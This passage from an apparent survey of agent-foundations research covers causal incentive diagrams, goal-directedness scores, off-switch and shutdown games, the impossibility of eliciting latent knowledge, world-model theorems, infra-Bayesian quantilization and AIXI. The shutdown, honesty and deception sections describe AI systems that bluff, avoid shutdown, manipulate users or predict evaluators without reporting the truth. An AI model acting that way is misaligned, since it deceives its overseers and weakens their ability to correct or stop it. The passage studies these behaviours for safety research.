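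The same idea supports a definition of deception, built on definitions of belief and intention that refer only to behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the definition with a defender who is usually strong and occasionally weak. An attacker attacks only if the defender retreats, so even a weak defender stands firm to look strong. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would be content with the honest policy of retreating when weak. The defender therefore intends its bluff to prevent the attack.

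### Measuring goal-directedness

The incentive criteria assume that agents act optimally, but real systems make mistakes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

For each level of success that is possible for the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The score uses whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithmic score is

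0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the goal.

If the goal is unknown, a computer can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behavior. In experiments on a small grid with a cliff, goal-directedness scores fell as policies became more random. When a larger goal area made the task easier, the score for the known goal also fell, because success was weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing that goal. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, as if pursuing a narrower goal.

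The score depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest score, because a utility function can be made to reward exactly the actions that policy takes. Measuring a language model's goals in terms of the text it produces would therefore reveal little.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their cases are weak objections to MacDermott and colleagues' score. If the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, its score for reaching the hole is zero, which is correct because its choice provides no evidence of that goal. Their question about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just food, and the score can't separate these goals in an environment where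 they all lead to the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this, since they describe the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

### Shutdown

Researchers first used a game to study whether an AI system would have an incentive to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −12 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 5 on average because a rational human allows the action only when it is good. A robot that shares the human's interests therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

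This depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and shares its goals. For instance, an AI that has seen a test result the human can't see may serve those goals better by acting without asking.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a causal influence model to cover a wider range of cases, including irrational humans. In their example, a chatbot tries to keep a user talking and could manipulate the user's decision to end the conversation. The AI makes one decision before the human's request and another after it. Carey and Everitt define safe behaviour by three conditions:

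- obedience: the system shuts down whenever the human asks;
- vigilance: the human asks whenever continuing would be worse in expectation than shutting down;
- caution: shutting the system down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system does the human no harm on average. The system continues only when that is at least as good as shutting down, and shutting down is itself worth at least zero. Without the third condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never ask it to stop.

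The guarantee still permits a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect is positive. It also requires a human who knows enough to be vigilant. But researchers can use the common model to find gaps in earlier proposals. For example, one proposal gives the AI a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown instruction. This removes the incentive to influence the instruction, but leaves the AI with no reason to keep the shutdown button working.

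### Honesty about what people cannot check

The most substantial recent result in this notation concerns eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it believes about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses one CID for the real environment and another for the AI's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the real environment, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's beliefs.

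Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label used in training is right. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and an AI that predicts what the engineer would say both get full marks. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training conditions, a training method that does not favor any agent over an equally capable one may produce the second kind of AI. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is dishonest.

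Christiano and colleagues had described this danger informally in 2021. The theorem adds exact conditions, which also show where to look for a solution. It doesn't apply to training that uses evidence from inside the network to favour honest agents over others that behave identically. It also concerns agents that respond optimally to every change in their environment. An earlier theorem shows that such agents must have learned the environment's causal structure.

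### What the modeller still has to supply

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the analyst must know the causal graph, but argues that much of it often follows from the system's design. Developers usually know what their system observes and what they reward it for. They are less likely to know how posts affect opinions, the part of the recommender's diagram that matters most.

Recent work partly automates the drawing of CIDs. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds utility nodes to a causal graph, given a value function. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws a CID of its own task, consults it before acting and revises it as it learns more. Such a diagram could help the model notice risks, but if the model leaves out an arrow, the criteria can lead to wrong conclusions even though they are sound.

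*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that the analysis is also limited because it is descriptive. It derives incentives from a given graph, but engineers may want to install an incentive in a running system and measure whether behaviour changes.

Even the experimental method of Kenton and colleagues begins with a list of variables chosen by the modeller. If the list leaves out what an agent really values, the algorithm labels the causes of that thing as the agent's utilities. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables. The modeller therefore partly decides where the agent's boundary lies, and the diagrams don't explain how an agent like Emmy, who is made of the same stuff as her world, comes to have a boundary.

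It may also be unrealistic to expect people and an advanced AI to share a list of variables. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They note that without this assumption, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something that has no counterpart in the AI's model of the world.

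## Theorems that capable agents must contain world models

When researchers draw a CID, they supply the causal structure of the environment themselves. A series of theorems concerns how much of that structure an agent must know to perform well. The topic connects three of the frameworks. The earliest theorem uses CIDs, Nayebi calls later ones selection theorems, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) links the question to the agent structure problem.

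The opposing view goes back to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal models because the world is its own best model. Engineers have since built systems that handle many tasks without an explicit model. The theorems imply that any such system that performs well enough across a wide enough range of tasks must still contain the information a model would hold.

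### Adapting to a changed environment

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work out what a system must know to adapt its policy well. They describe a task as a CID with one decision and one utility. The agent is told how the environment has changed, for instance that a variable has been forced to take a certain value, and must decide well without retraining. If its regret is low for every change in a large set, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact for an optimal agent, and when regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

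The proof works by finding the points where the best decision switches. In the umbrella example, carrying an umbrella is better when the chance of rain is above 20%. Suppose the real chance is 10%. A researcher who doesn't know this makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The total chance of rain is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1, which reaches 20% when *q* is 1/9. An optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella at that point, so the researcher can calculate the 10% from that value of *q*. If lowering the air pressure moves the switching point, then air pressure affects rain. With enough such experiments, the researcher can recover the whole graph of variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

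The conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment and with random mixtures of those changes. Its decision must not influence the variables that determine its utility, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This second condition allows prediction and diagnosis but excludes robots and most other agents that act on the world, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof to extend to them. The result also has rare exceptions, where a variable changes how widely the outcomes vary but not their average, so the best decision never depends on it.

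The theorem describes roughly the position of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain drug. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so to keep making good decisions, they must already know how the drug affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 small random environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how errors in the recovered model depend on regret.

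Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies for any other utility defined on the same variables. An agent trained for one narrow purpose across many changed environments would therefore have the information it needs to pursue quite different goals.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no rewards, and the agent sees the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out Kosoy's traps.

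The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must be deterministic, and for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability, and the world model in the theorem is this list of estimates.

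Suppose a push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. A researcher gives a robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. Either it presses a green button and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or it presses a red button and the door then opens more than *k* times. The robot must choose a button before it starts pushing, and it can't affect the count afterwards.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
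|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

An optimal robot switches from red to green when *k* reaches 3, which shows that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate. For a true probability *p* and *N* pushes, the error of a simple version of the estimate is at most

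√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*N*(1 − δ))).

For the door and 100 pushes, this bound is 0.046 if the robot is optimal and 0.145 if δ is 0.9, which allows the robot to succeed only a tenth as often as an optimal one. With 10,000 pushes, even the weaker robot's bound falls to about 0.014. An agent that achieves long goals at all must therefore carry accurate information about common events, though it can remain ignorant of rare ones. If one push in a thousand breaks the handle, the bound for an optimal robot and 100 pushes is 0.003, three times the probability of a break.

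Agents with only single-step goals don't need a model. Suppose the robot must open the door with its next action and can either push or pull. If it pushes, an observer learns only that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. Both might work 3% of the time, or both might work 97% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's choices for such goals put no limit on any transition probability. Nayebi points out that this explains why a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy the good regulator theorem.

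Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
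| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped little when the agent had seen only 500 steps, because it knew little about the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked because the agents' average regret was low. This is encouraging for real systems, which also tend to have gaps in their abilities. However, the agents planned with explicit models that they had learned, which the extraction method could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

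### Random choices and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random, provided that δ is below ½. The proof needs this limit because a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose a button always has at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the door does. The error bound is also looser for agents that choose at random. With 100 pushes and a δ of 0.2, the bound for the door is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic robot.

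Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most three openings in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of openings and failures, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pushes. A deterministic agent can instead choose between two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row. An optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one opening (0.3), but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door's probability of opening lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

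Nayebi drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and assumes only that its regret is low on average. The main step is to treat each goal as a bet on one of two outcomes. Suppose their chances are 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that bets on the wrong one gives up 0.6, which is 75% of the best possible 0.8. If regret is measured as a share of the best possible success rate, it is therefore 0.75 times the chance of choosing wrongly, and a regret of 0.05 allows a wrong choice about 7% of the time. In general,

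regret = *w* · 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*),

where *w* is the chance of choosing wrongly and *m* is how far the outcomes' chances are from ½. Bets at nearly even odds reveal little. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent could choose wrongly every time and have a regret of only 0.04.

To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to the number of trials *n*, subtracts a half and divides by *n*:

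estimate = (sum of the probabilities − ½) / *n*.

With ten pushes, an optimal robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, so the estimate is 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, it does so for every *k* from 0 to 29, and the estimate is 29.5/100 = 0.295. The formula also works for a less decisive robot. If, with ten pushes, it chooses "more than *k*" with probability 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for *k* from 0 to 4, and never for larger *k*, the probabilities add up to 3.1 and the estimate is 2.6/10 = 0.26.

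The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. Under the original theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as goals get longer, provided δ is below 1. But an agent with an average regret of 0.05 may have learned nothing about one transition in twenty, so some error can remain however long the goals are. Nayebi also lists *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal et al., 2026) among the recent extensions that recover a model in fully observed environments.

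### Hidden states and memory

Cifuentes's result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. After choosing a button, a blindfolded robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It only needs to know the door's probability of opening, which determines the right button to press. Because the goals refer to the true state of the door, the robot may succeed without ever finding out that it has.

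Cifuentes acknowledges how much this depends on the goals. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. The theorem also does not explain how a blindfolded robot could have learned the probability.

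Nayebi's version for hidden states uses only things the agent can observe. In each test, the agent bets on whether a series of actions will produce a given result. Suppose a robot is looking at a closed drawer. If it earlier saw someone put keys in, it has an 80% chance of finding keys there. If it saw someone take keys out, the chance is 20%. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must bet on finding keys equally often in both, so its regret, averaged over the two, is 0.375 however it bets. A robot with a lower average regret must remember what it saw. In this sense, a capable agent's memory resembles beliefs.

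Such bets show only which result is likelier. A robot that should be 60% confident and one that should be 90% confident would bet the same way. Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent's answers to all such tests may not reveal the probabilities. Letting the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. If the lotteries' chances are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, an optimal robot that is 80% likely to find keys in the drawer prefers the drawer to eight of the ten lotteries, which gives an estimate of 0.8. The ticket for rain in Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem serves the same purpose. Nayebi's theorem is more realistic than Wentworth's because it allows some regret and does not require the smallest possible memory.

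Nayebi does assume minimal memory to prove a further result, that two agents have the same memory states, up to relabelling, if both do well on the same tests and store no distinctions they don't need. Nayebi also shows that if the conditions an agent faces can change in a way that reverses its best bet, its memory must keep track of those conditions. Nayebi compares the memory variables that do this to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but the theorem shows only that the agent must keep the information, not that the information works like an emotion.

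### What "contains" means

*World model* has several meanings in AI research. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The theorems imply only that someone who can question an agent could work out the transition probabilities from its answers. They do not imply that the agent has one of these models inside it, though "agents contain world models" could easily be read that way.

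A list of answers satisfies this definition. For ten pushes of the door, the list has eleven entries: red for *k* = 0, 1 and 2, and green for every *k* from 3 to 10. The list contains a model of the door in the same sense as an agent that calculates the answers, because anyone can read the estimate of 0.25 from it. Altair's giant look-up table would also satisfy the definition if it covered all the goals, and so would Flint's tangled agent.

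Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The claim is still substantive. The extraction method receives only the agent's choices, so the information about the environment must come from the agent. In a neural network, the choices depend on the internal activations, so the activations must contain that information.

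Only experiments on a network's internals can show what form its world model takes. Richens and Everitt cite experiments on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's activations, and when they changed this representation, the network's predictions changed to match. This is evidence, which the theorems can't provide, that part of the network represents the world and affects its behaviour.

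These theorems therefore solve only a small part of the agent structure problem. They don't show that agents have the separate modules that Wentworth requires, and several of them cover only fully observed Markov decision processes, which Wentworth excludes. Nayebi's results for hidden states come closer to what Wentworth wants. One of them concerns "informational modularity", but this means only that an agent tested on several groups of tasks must remember the distinctions that each group requires. The agent could store them all in a single memory with no separate modules. None of the theorems shows that an agent must contain a planner, and because the goals come from outside, none shows that an agent represents values of its own. Cross's theorem about automata concerns internal structure, but that structure is much simpler than a world model.

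The extracted model is also incomplete. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a hidden coin. In one version, the lamp lights if the coin lands heads, whichever button someone presses. In the other, the left button lights the lamp on heads and the right button lights it on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both versions, so even a perfect agent can make the same choices in both. But if someone pressed the left button and the lamp lit, pressing the right button instead would also have lit it in the first version but not in the second.

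Nayebi uses an example like this to prove that the transition probabilities don't always determine the answers to counterfactual questions. The extracted probabilities are therefore not always enough to apply the causal framework's definition of an instrumental control incentive, which involves what a variable would have been under a different decision.

They also don't show how variables that change at the same moment affect each other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changes in the environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment.

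### Do the diagnostic goals resemble real tasks?

The proofs need agents that do well on some unusual goals, such as betting on how often a door will open in ten pushes, when people would normally just ask a robot to open the door. Harwood and colleagues write that this class of goals "feels unnatural" and note that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. This objection is serious because an agent that chooses correctly between such bets is almost answering direct questions about the probabilities, so it is less surprising that its answers contain them.

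Richens and colleagues reply in part that their proof needs only a small set of these goals, and that other sets would probably work too. They also give a more ordinary example, in which a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer. Suppose the repair has three steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and the robot has a 70% chance of finding an engineer. The repair works 73% of the time, so the robot should attempt it. This choice shows only that the repair is more likely to succeed than the search. But to choose well many times, as engineers became easier or harder to find, the robot would need a more exact estimate of the repair's chance of success. Varied practical tasks can therefore reveal an agent's probability estimates as the artificial bets do, but only for probabilities that affect some choice.

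Harwood and colleagues replace the unusual goals with one ordinary reward function, which can be any non-constant function of the state. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, learning an agent's optimal policy for that reward function provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions.

In outline, the proof starts from the *m*ⁿ possible policies that pick one of *m* actions in each of *n* states. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/*m*ⁿ of the total.

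With 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment, this comes to about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with one goal therefore carries some information about its environment, but far too little to reconstruct it. The theorem doesn't specify what form this information takes. So far, it applies only to deterministic, memoryless agents that are exactly optimal and see the whole state.

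Real agents are also unevenly capable. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give the example of web tasks, where success often depends on a single step such as logging in. They prove that for any δ below 1, a deterministic, memoryless policy that is not optimal will fall short of the required success rate on some goal, though that goal may be very deep. Small shortfalls multiply, so an agent that performs each step 90% as well as possible performs a sequence of 50 steps only 0.5% as well. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum depth. But it means that imperfect agents of this kind can't keep the same δ as goals get ever longer, which is the condition under which the extracted model would become arbitrarily accurate.

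Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on whether a door opens, its choices reveal the probability that the door opens, even if the agent fails at everything else. With 100 trials and a δ of 0.05, the error in that probability is at most 0.017. This suits agents with uneven abilities better than a guarantee about the whole environment. However, the main algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it, so in that form it can only confirm a probability the tester already knows.

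## Claims that one framework contains another

The world-model theorems draw on CIDs, selection theorems and the agent structure problem, but that doesn't make any of these frameworks part of another. A researcher who claims that framework A contains framework B may mean any of three things:

- **Subsumption:** B is a special case of A. Fixing some of A's settings should give exactly B's definitions, and every theorem about A in general then holds for B.
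- **Rewriting:** B's objects have a description in A's terms. This is useful only if A's theorems or algorithms then reveal something about B that nobody had to put in by hand.
- **Listing:** A counts B's question among its own problems. The test is whether A has an answer.

nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in a mathematical wiki, gives a clear example of subsumption. Infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions. A credal set with one member is an ordinary distribution, and an infradistribution in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0 is a credal set. A regret bound for robust Markov decision processes therefore also holds for ordinary ones, although a bound made for the ordinary case may be tighter.

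### Two rewritings with opposite results

Expected utility is a special case of the infra-Bayesian rule. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy also points out that infra-Bayesianism can be put in von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) form, as a zero-sum game against an adversary called Murphy. The two claims are compatible because restating infra-Bayesianism in VNM form doesn't stop expected utility from being a special case of it.

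In the game for the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the agent picks a bet, Murphy picks the chance of heads, and Murphy wins whatever the agent loses. The agent can guarantee itself 0 by abstaining. Murphy can hold it to 0 by picking 0.4 two-thirds of the time and 0.7 otherwise, since heads then comes up half the time and no bet makes money on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in every finite game of this kind, the most the agent can guarantee itself equals the least Murphy can hold it to.

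The theorem therefore implies that each maximin agent behaves in a way that some Bayesian would also find optimal, in this case a Bayesian who thinks the coin is fair. Game theory also lets us find the best strategy by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The table can be enormous, so this doesn't contradict Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results. After the rewriting, the VNM axioms describe the two players, but one of them is imaginary, and the agent's own preferences between bets still violate the independence axiom.

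Kosoy also rewrites agnostic learning, where a learner competes with whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. She turns each hypothesis into an infra-Bayesian law that allows for some distance between the hypothesis and the real environment. Learning these laws is then equivalent to learning the hypotheses agnostically. As far as Kosoy can tell, an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent has no such guarantee, but an agent that is optimal for a prior over the laws does.

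Another rewriting works for every policy but preserves nothing from the original framework. It uses the kind of trivial utility function that made the twitching creature a perfect maximiser, which rewards a policy for doing exactly what it does. Every policy maximises its own function of this kind, in every environment and under every prior.

For the diner who trades pizza slices in a circle, such a function assigns maximum utility to accepting every swap. The diner still never ends up with less utility than they could have had, but only because losing money no longer counts as a loss. The function also can't predict whether the diner would accept a slice with sausage, because one must already know the answer to write down the function's value for that case.

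Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have used this sort of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. Kosoy disagrees, because ADAM penalises goals as contrived as this one. She doesn't expect ADAM to identify a goal for a rock. But for a highly agentic policy, she expects the inferred goal to be fairly stable when the programming language used to measure description length changes.

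### Quantilization and Nash bargaining

Kosoy also claimed that quantilization and Nash bargaining are special cases of infra-Bayesianism and announced an article by Alexander Appel that would show how. Within a few weeks Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*.

Jessica Taylor proposed **quantilization** as a way to limit how hard an AI optimises. The AI starts with a reference distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It then picks at random from the top fraction of that distribution, such as the best 1%, instead of taking the single best action. The usual objection is that an expected utility maximiser gains nothing by randomising unless the options are tied, so an AI that could rewrite itself would remove the randomness. Appel looks for a goal under which randomising is the best choice.

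Suppose a person would choose equally often among ten plans, and the AI estimates their values as 1, 2 and so on up to 10. The AI believes only that its estimates are wrong by at most 0.5 on average across the ten plans, or by 5 in total. In the worst case, all of the error falls where it does the most harm:

| Choice | Estimated value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan | 10 | 5 |
| One of the best two at random | 9.5 | 7 |
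| One of the best three | 9 | 7.33 |
| One of the best four | 8.5 | 7.25 |
| Any of the ten | 5.5 | 5 |

The whole error of 5 could fall on the best plan, but if the AI picks at random among three plans instead of always taking the best one, an error of 5 on one of them reduces the expected value by only a third as much. This gives a worst case of 7.33. No other lottery over the plans has a better one, so the AI quantilizes with a fraction of 30%.

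In general, let *U* be the estimated utility, *V* the true one and ν the reference distribution. The AI considers every *V* for which

∫|*U* − *V*| dν ≤ ε,

and a lottery μ is then worth E_μ[*U*] minus ε times the largest ratio of μ to ν. Taylor and Kosoy had already worked out this case. Appel extends it by raising the errors to a power *p* before averaging them and taking the *p*-th root afterwards. The best lottery then gives each option a probability proportional to

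ν · max(*U* − *b*, 0)^(*p*−1)

for some threshold *b*. With *p* = 1, this is quantilization. With *p* = 2 and a threshold of 7, the plans with estimates of 10, 9 and 8 get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. As *p* grows without limit, the AI simply takes the best plan.

The uncertainty here is about the utility function, whereas a credal set expresses uncertainty about the world. Appel calls a set of utility functions judged by its worst member an **infrafunction**. But one can treat the true utility as a fact about the environment that Murphy chooses. This makes the problem ordinary infra-Bayesianism again, so Kosoy's claim about quantilization is correct.

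The subsumption also yields a theorem, proved by Appel, that an agent with an infrafunction can update it so that the agent never expects to do better by adopting a different goal. As in the urn example, the update must track what would have happened in cases that did not occur.

A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* objected that most of the difficulty is in keeping the error bound small. Suppose one of the ten plans is to build a second AI that maximises the estimates without randomising. If this plan has an estimated value of 10 and a true value of −1,000, the average error is at least 101, not 0.5, and the quantilizer chooses it a third of the time. The guarantee therefore needs a reference distribution in which such plans are very rare, and the commenter doubts that simple distributions distinguish them from harmless ones. This is a serious objection to relying on quantilizers,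 but it doesn't affect the derivation.

For Nash bargaining, Appel proves that the geometric mean of several utilities is an infrafunction. The proof relies on a theorem that an infrafunction can also be described as a concave rule for scoring lotteries, meaning that a mixture scores at least as high as the average of its parts. The theorem implies that some worst case corresponds to the geometric mean, but Appel didn't know which one.

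For two people, a standard inequality supplies an answer. If *a* and *b* are their expected utilities, then

√(*ab*) = the lowest value of ½(*t*·*a* + *b*/*t*) over all *t* > 0.

In this version, Murphy chooses *t*, the exchange rate between the two people's utilities. If Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0, Murphy can make Ann's utility almost worthless, so the outcome scores 0. If a fair coin decides who gets the 1, each has an expected utility of ½, and the score is ½ even at the worst exchange rate, *t* = 1. The coin toss scores higher than either of its outcomes because it hedges against an unfavourable exchange rate.

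Appel's update also explains Garrabrant's example of a couple who had an 80% chance of moving to California and chose Atlanta as the fallback. Once the move falls through, the update multiplies each person's utility for a city by 0.2 and adds what they would have gained from California, which is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for Alice and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 for Bob. Atlanta then scores 2.2 × 7.4 = 16.28 and Boston scores 2 × 7.8 = 15.6. These are the same scores as in the original plan, so the couple have no reason to change their minds, but they still have to remember the odds.

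The connection also lets geometric rationality merge agents that are themselves the result of a merger. One commenter, who was already studying the same objects, noted that Nash bargaining takes in utility functions and produces only a choice, whereas a geometric mean of infrafunctions is another infrafunction. The commenter also reports that the geometric mean exists, up to a change of scale, for an endless list of ever more extreme utility functions that has no ordinary average. Suppose the functions alternate between favouring X and favouring Y, with weighted stakes of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The running total in favour of X is then 2, −2, 6, −10 and never settles, so the ordinary average doesn't exist.

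Appel concludes that infrafunctions unify geometric averaging, quantilizers, worst-case reasoning and several other ideas. This is correct, but nearly every concave scoring rule is an infrafunction, so belonging to the framework means little more than being concave. Appel's results also don't settle where the zero point for bargaining comes from or how to group the parties, two questions that Garrabrant left open. Infra-Bayesianism therefore contains the formula for Nash bargaining but not all of geometric rationality.

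Another theorem in the post covers more. It shows that any process that searches for a high value of a function is equivalent to taking the best option from a restricted set of lotteries, provided the process meets four conditions. But Appel urges readers to work out how their favourite process breaks these conditions. One condition is that doubling every value doubles the result. Softmax, which chooses options with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of their values, fails this condition. It gets 0.73 on average when the values are 1 and 0, but 1.76, more than double, when they are 2 and 0. Because some processes don't meet the conditions, this rewriting has content that the trivial utility function lacks.

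### Shared questions and shared labels

The LTA's link to selection theorems is much looser. Kosoy cites Wentworth's program as related to her fifth problem, descriptive agent theory, so this is a listing. The conclusion of a selection theorem could be stated in terms of ADAM, for instance that a certain kind of training produces policies with at least a certain ADAM score. Nobody has proved such a theorem, and it would not provide the internal structure that Wentworth wants, because ADAM measures only behaviour.

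Wentworth classifies the coherence theorems, the Kelly criterion and the good regulator theorem as selection theorems. All three fit his definition, but no general theorem about selection implies them. The only derivation within this group shows that Kelly betting is a case of expected utility maximisation. The good regulator theorem doesn't follow from either Kelly betting or expected utility maximisation.

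The label has had some practical use, because Wentworth asked the same questions about each theorem and so found gaps, such as that the coherence theorems leave out internal state. CIDs have similarly unified other proposals by giving them one notation, but they have the advantage that theorems about incentives apply to any diagram drawn in it.

### Starting from AIXI

Cole Wyeth, who wrote *We are confused about agency*, has proposed universal AI, the older theory built around AIXI, as the common frame. Wyeth's series *AIXI Agent foundations* argues that it should be a central paradigm for the field. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* notes that agent foundations researchers often use AIXI as a negative example, and they usually describe its failings informally. Wyeth wants to state these failings exactly within the theory, and expects that many can be repaired there or don't arise in practice.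 In December 2025, for example, Wyeth posted work on a version of AIXI with general utility functions.

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth founded, now pursues this approach. Wyeth's "modest stance" is that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problem of aligning a superintelligence. The central difficulty is how to teach an agent to act on our behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes no traps, so it can't represent this problem. Wyeth's group also doesn't want to begin with provably efficient algorithms, because it would then essentially have to replace deep learning.

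The group's open questions include how embedded agents should reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computation affect the preference for simple explanations. The group is also interested in nonrealizability. All of these are close to problems on Kosoy's list, which itself starts from AIXI. Either program could be said to contain the other on these grounds, so listing another program's problems is weak evidence of containing it. The programs differ in strategy, since Kosoy is replacing large parts of AIXI and Wyeth hopes to repair it.

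In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth also tentatively suggests that the dynamics of AIXI may already capture what researchers want to understand about inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues something other than what its training rewarded. However, AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, whereas a trained network may not be pursuing reward at all.

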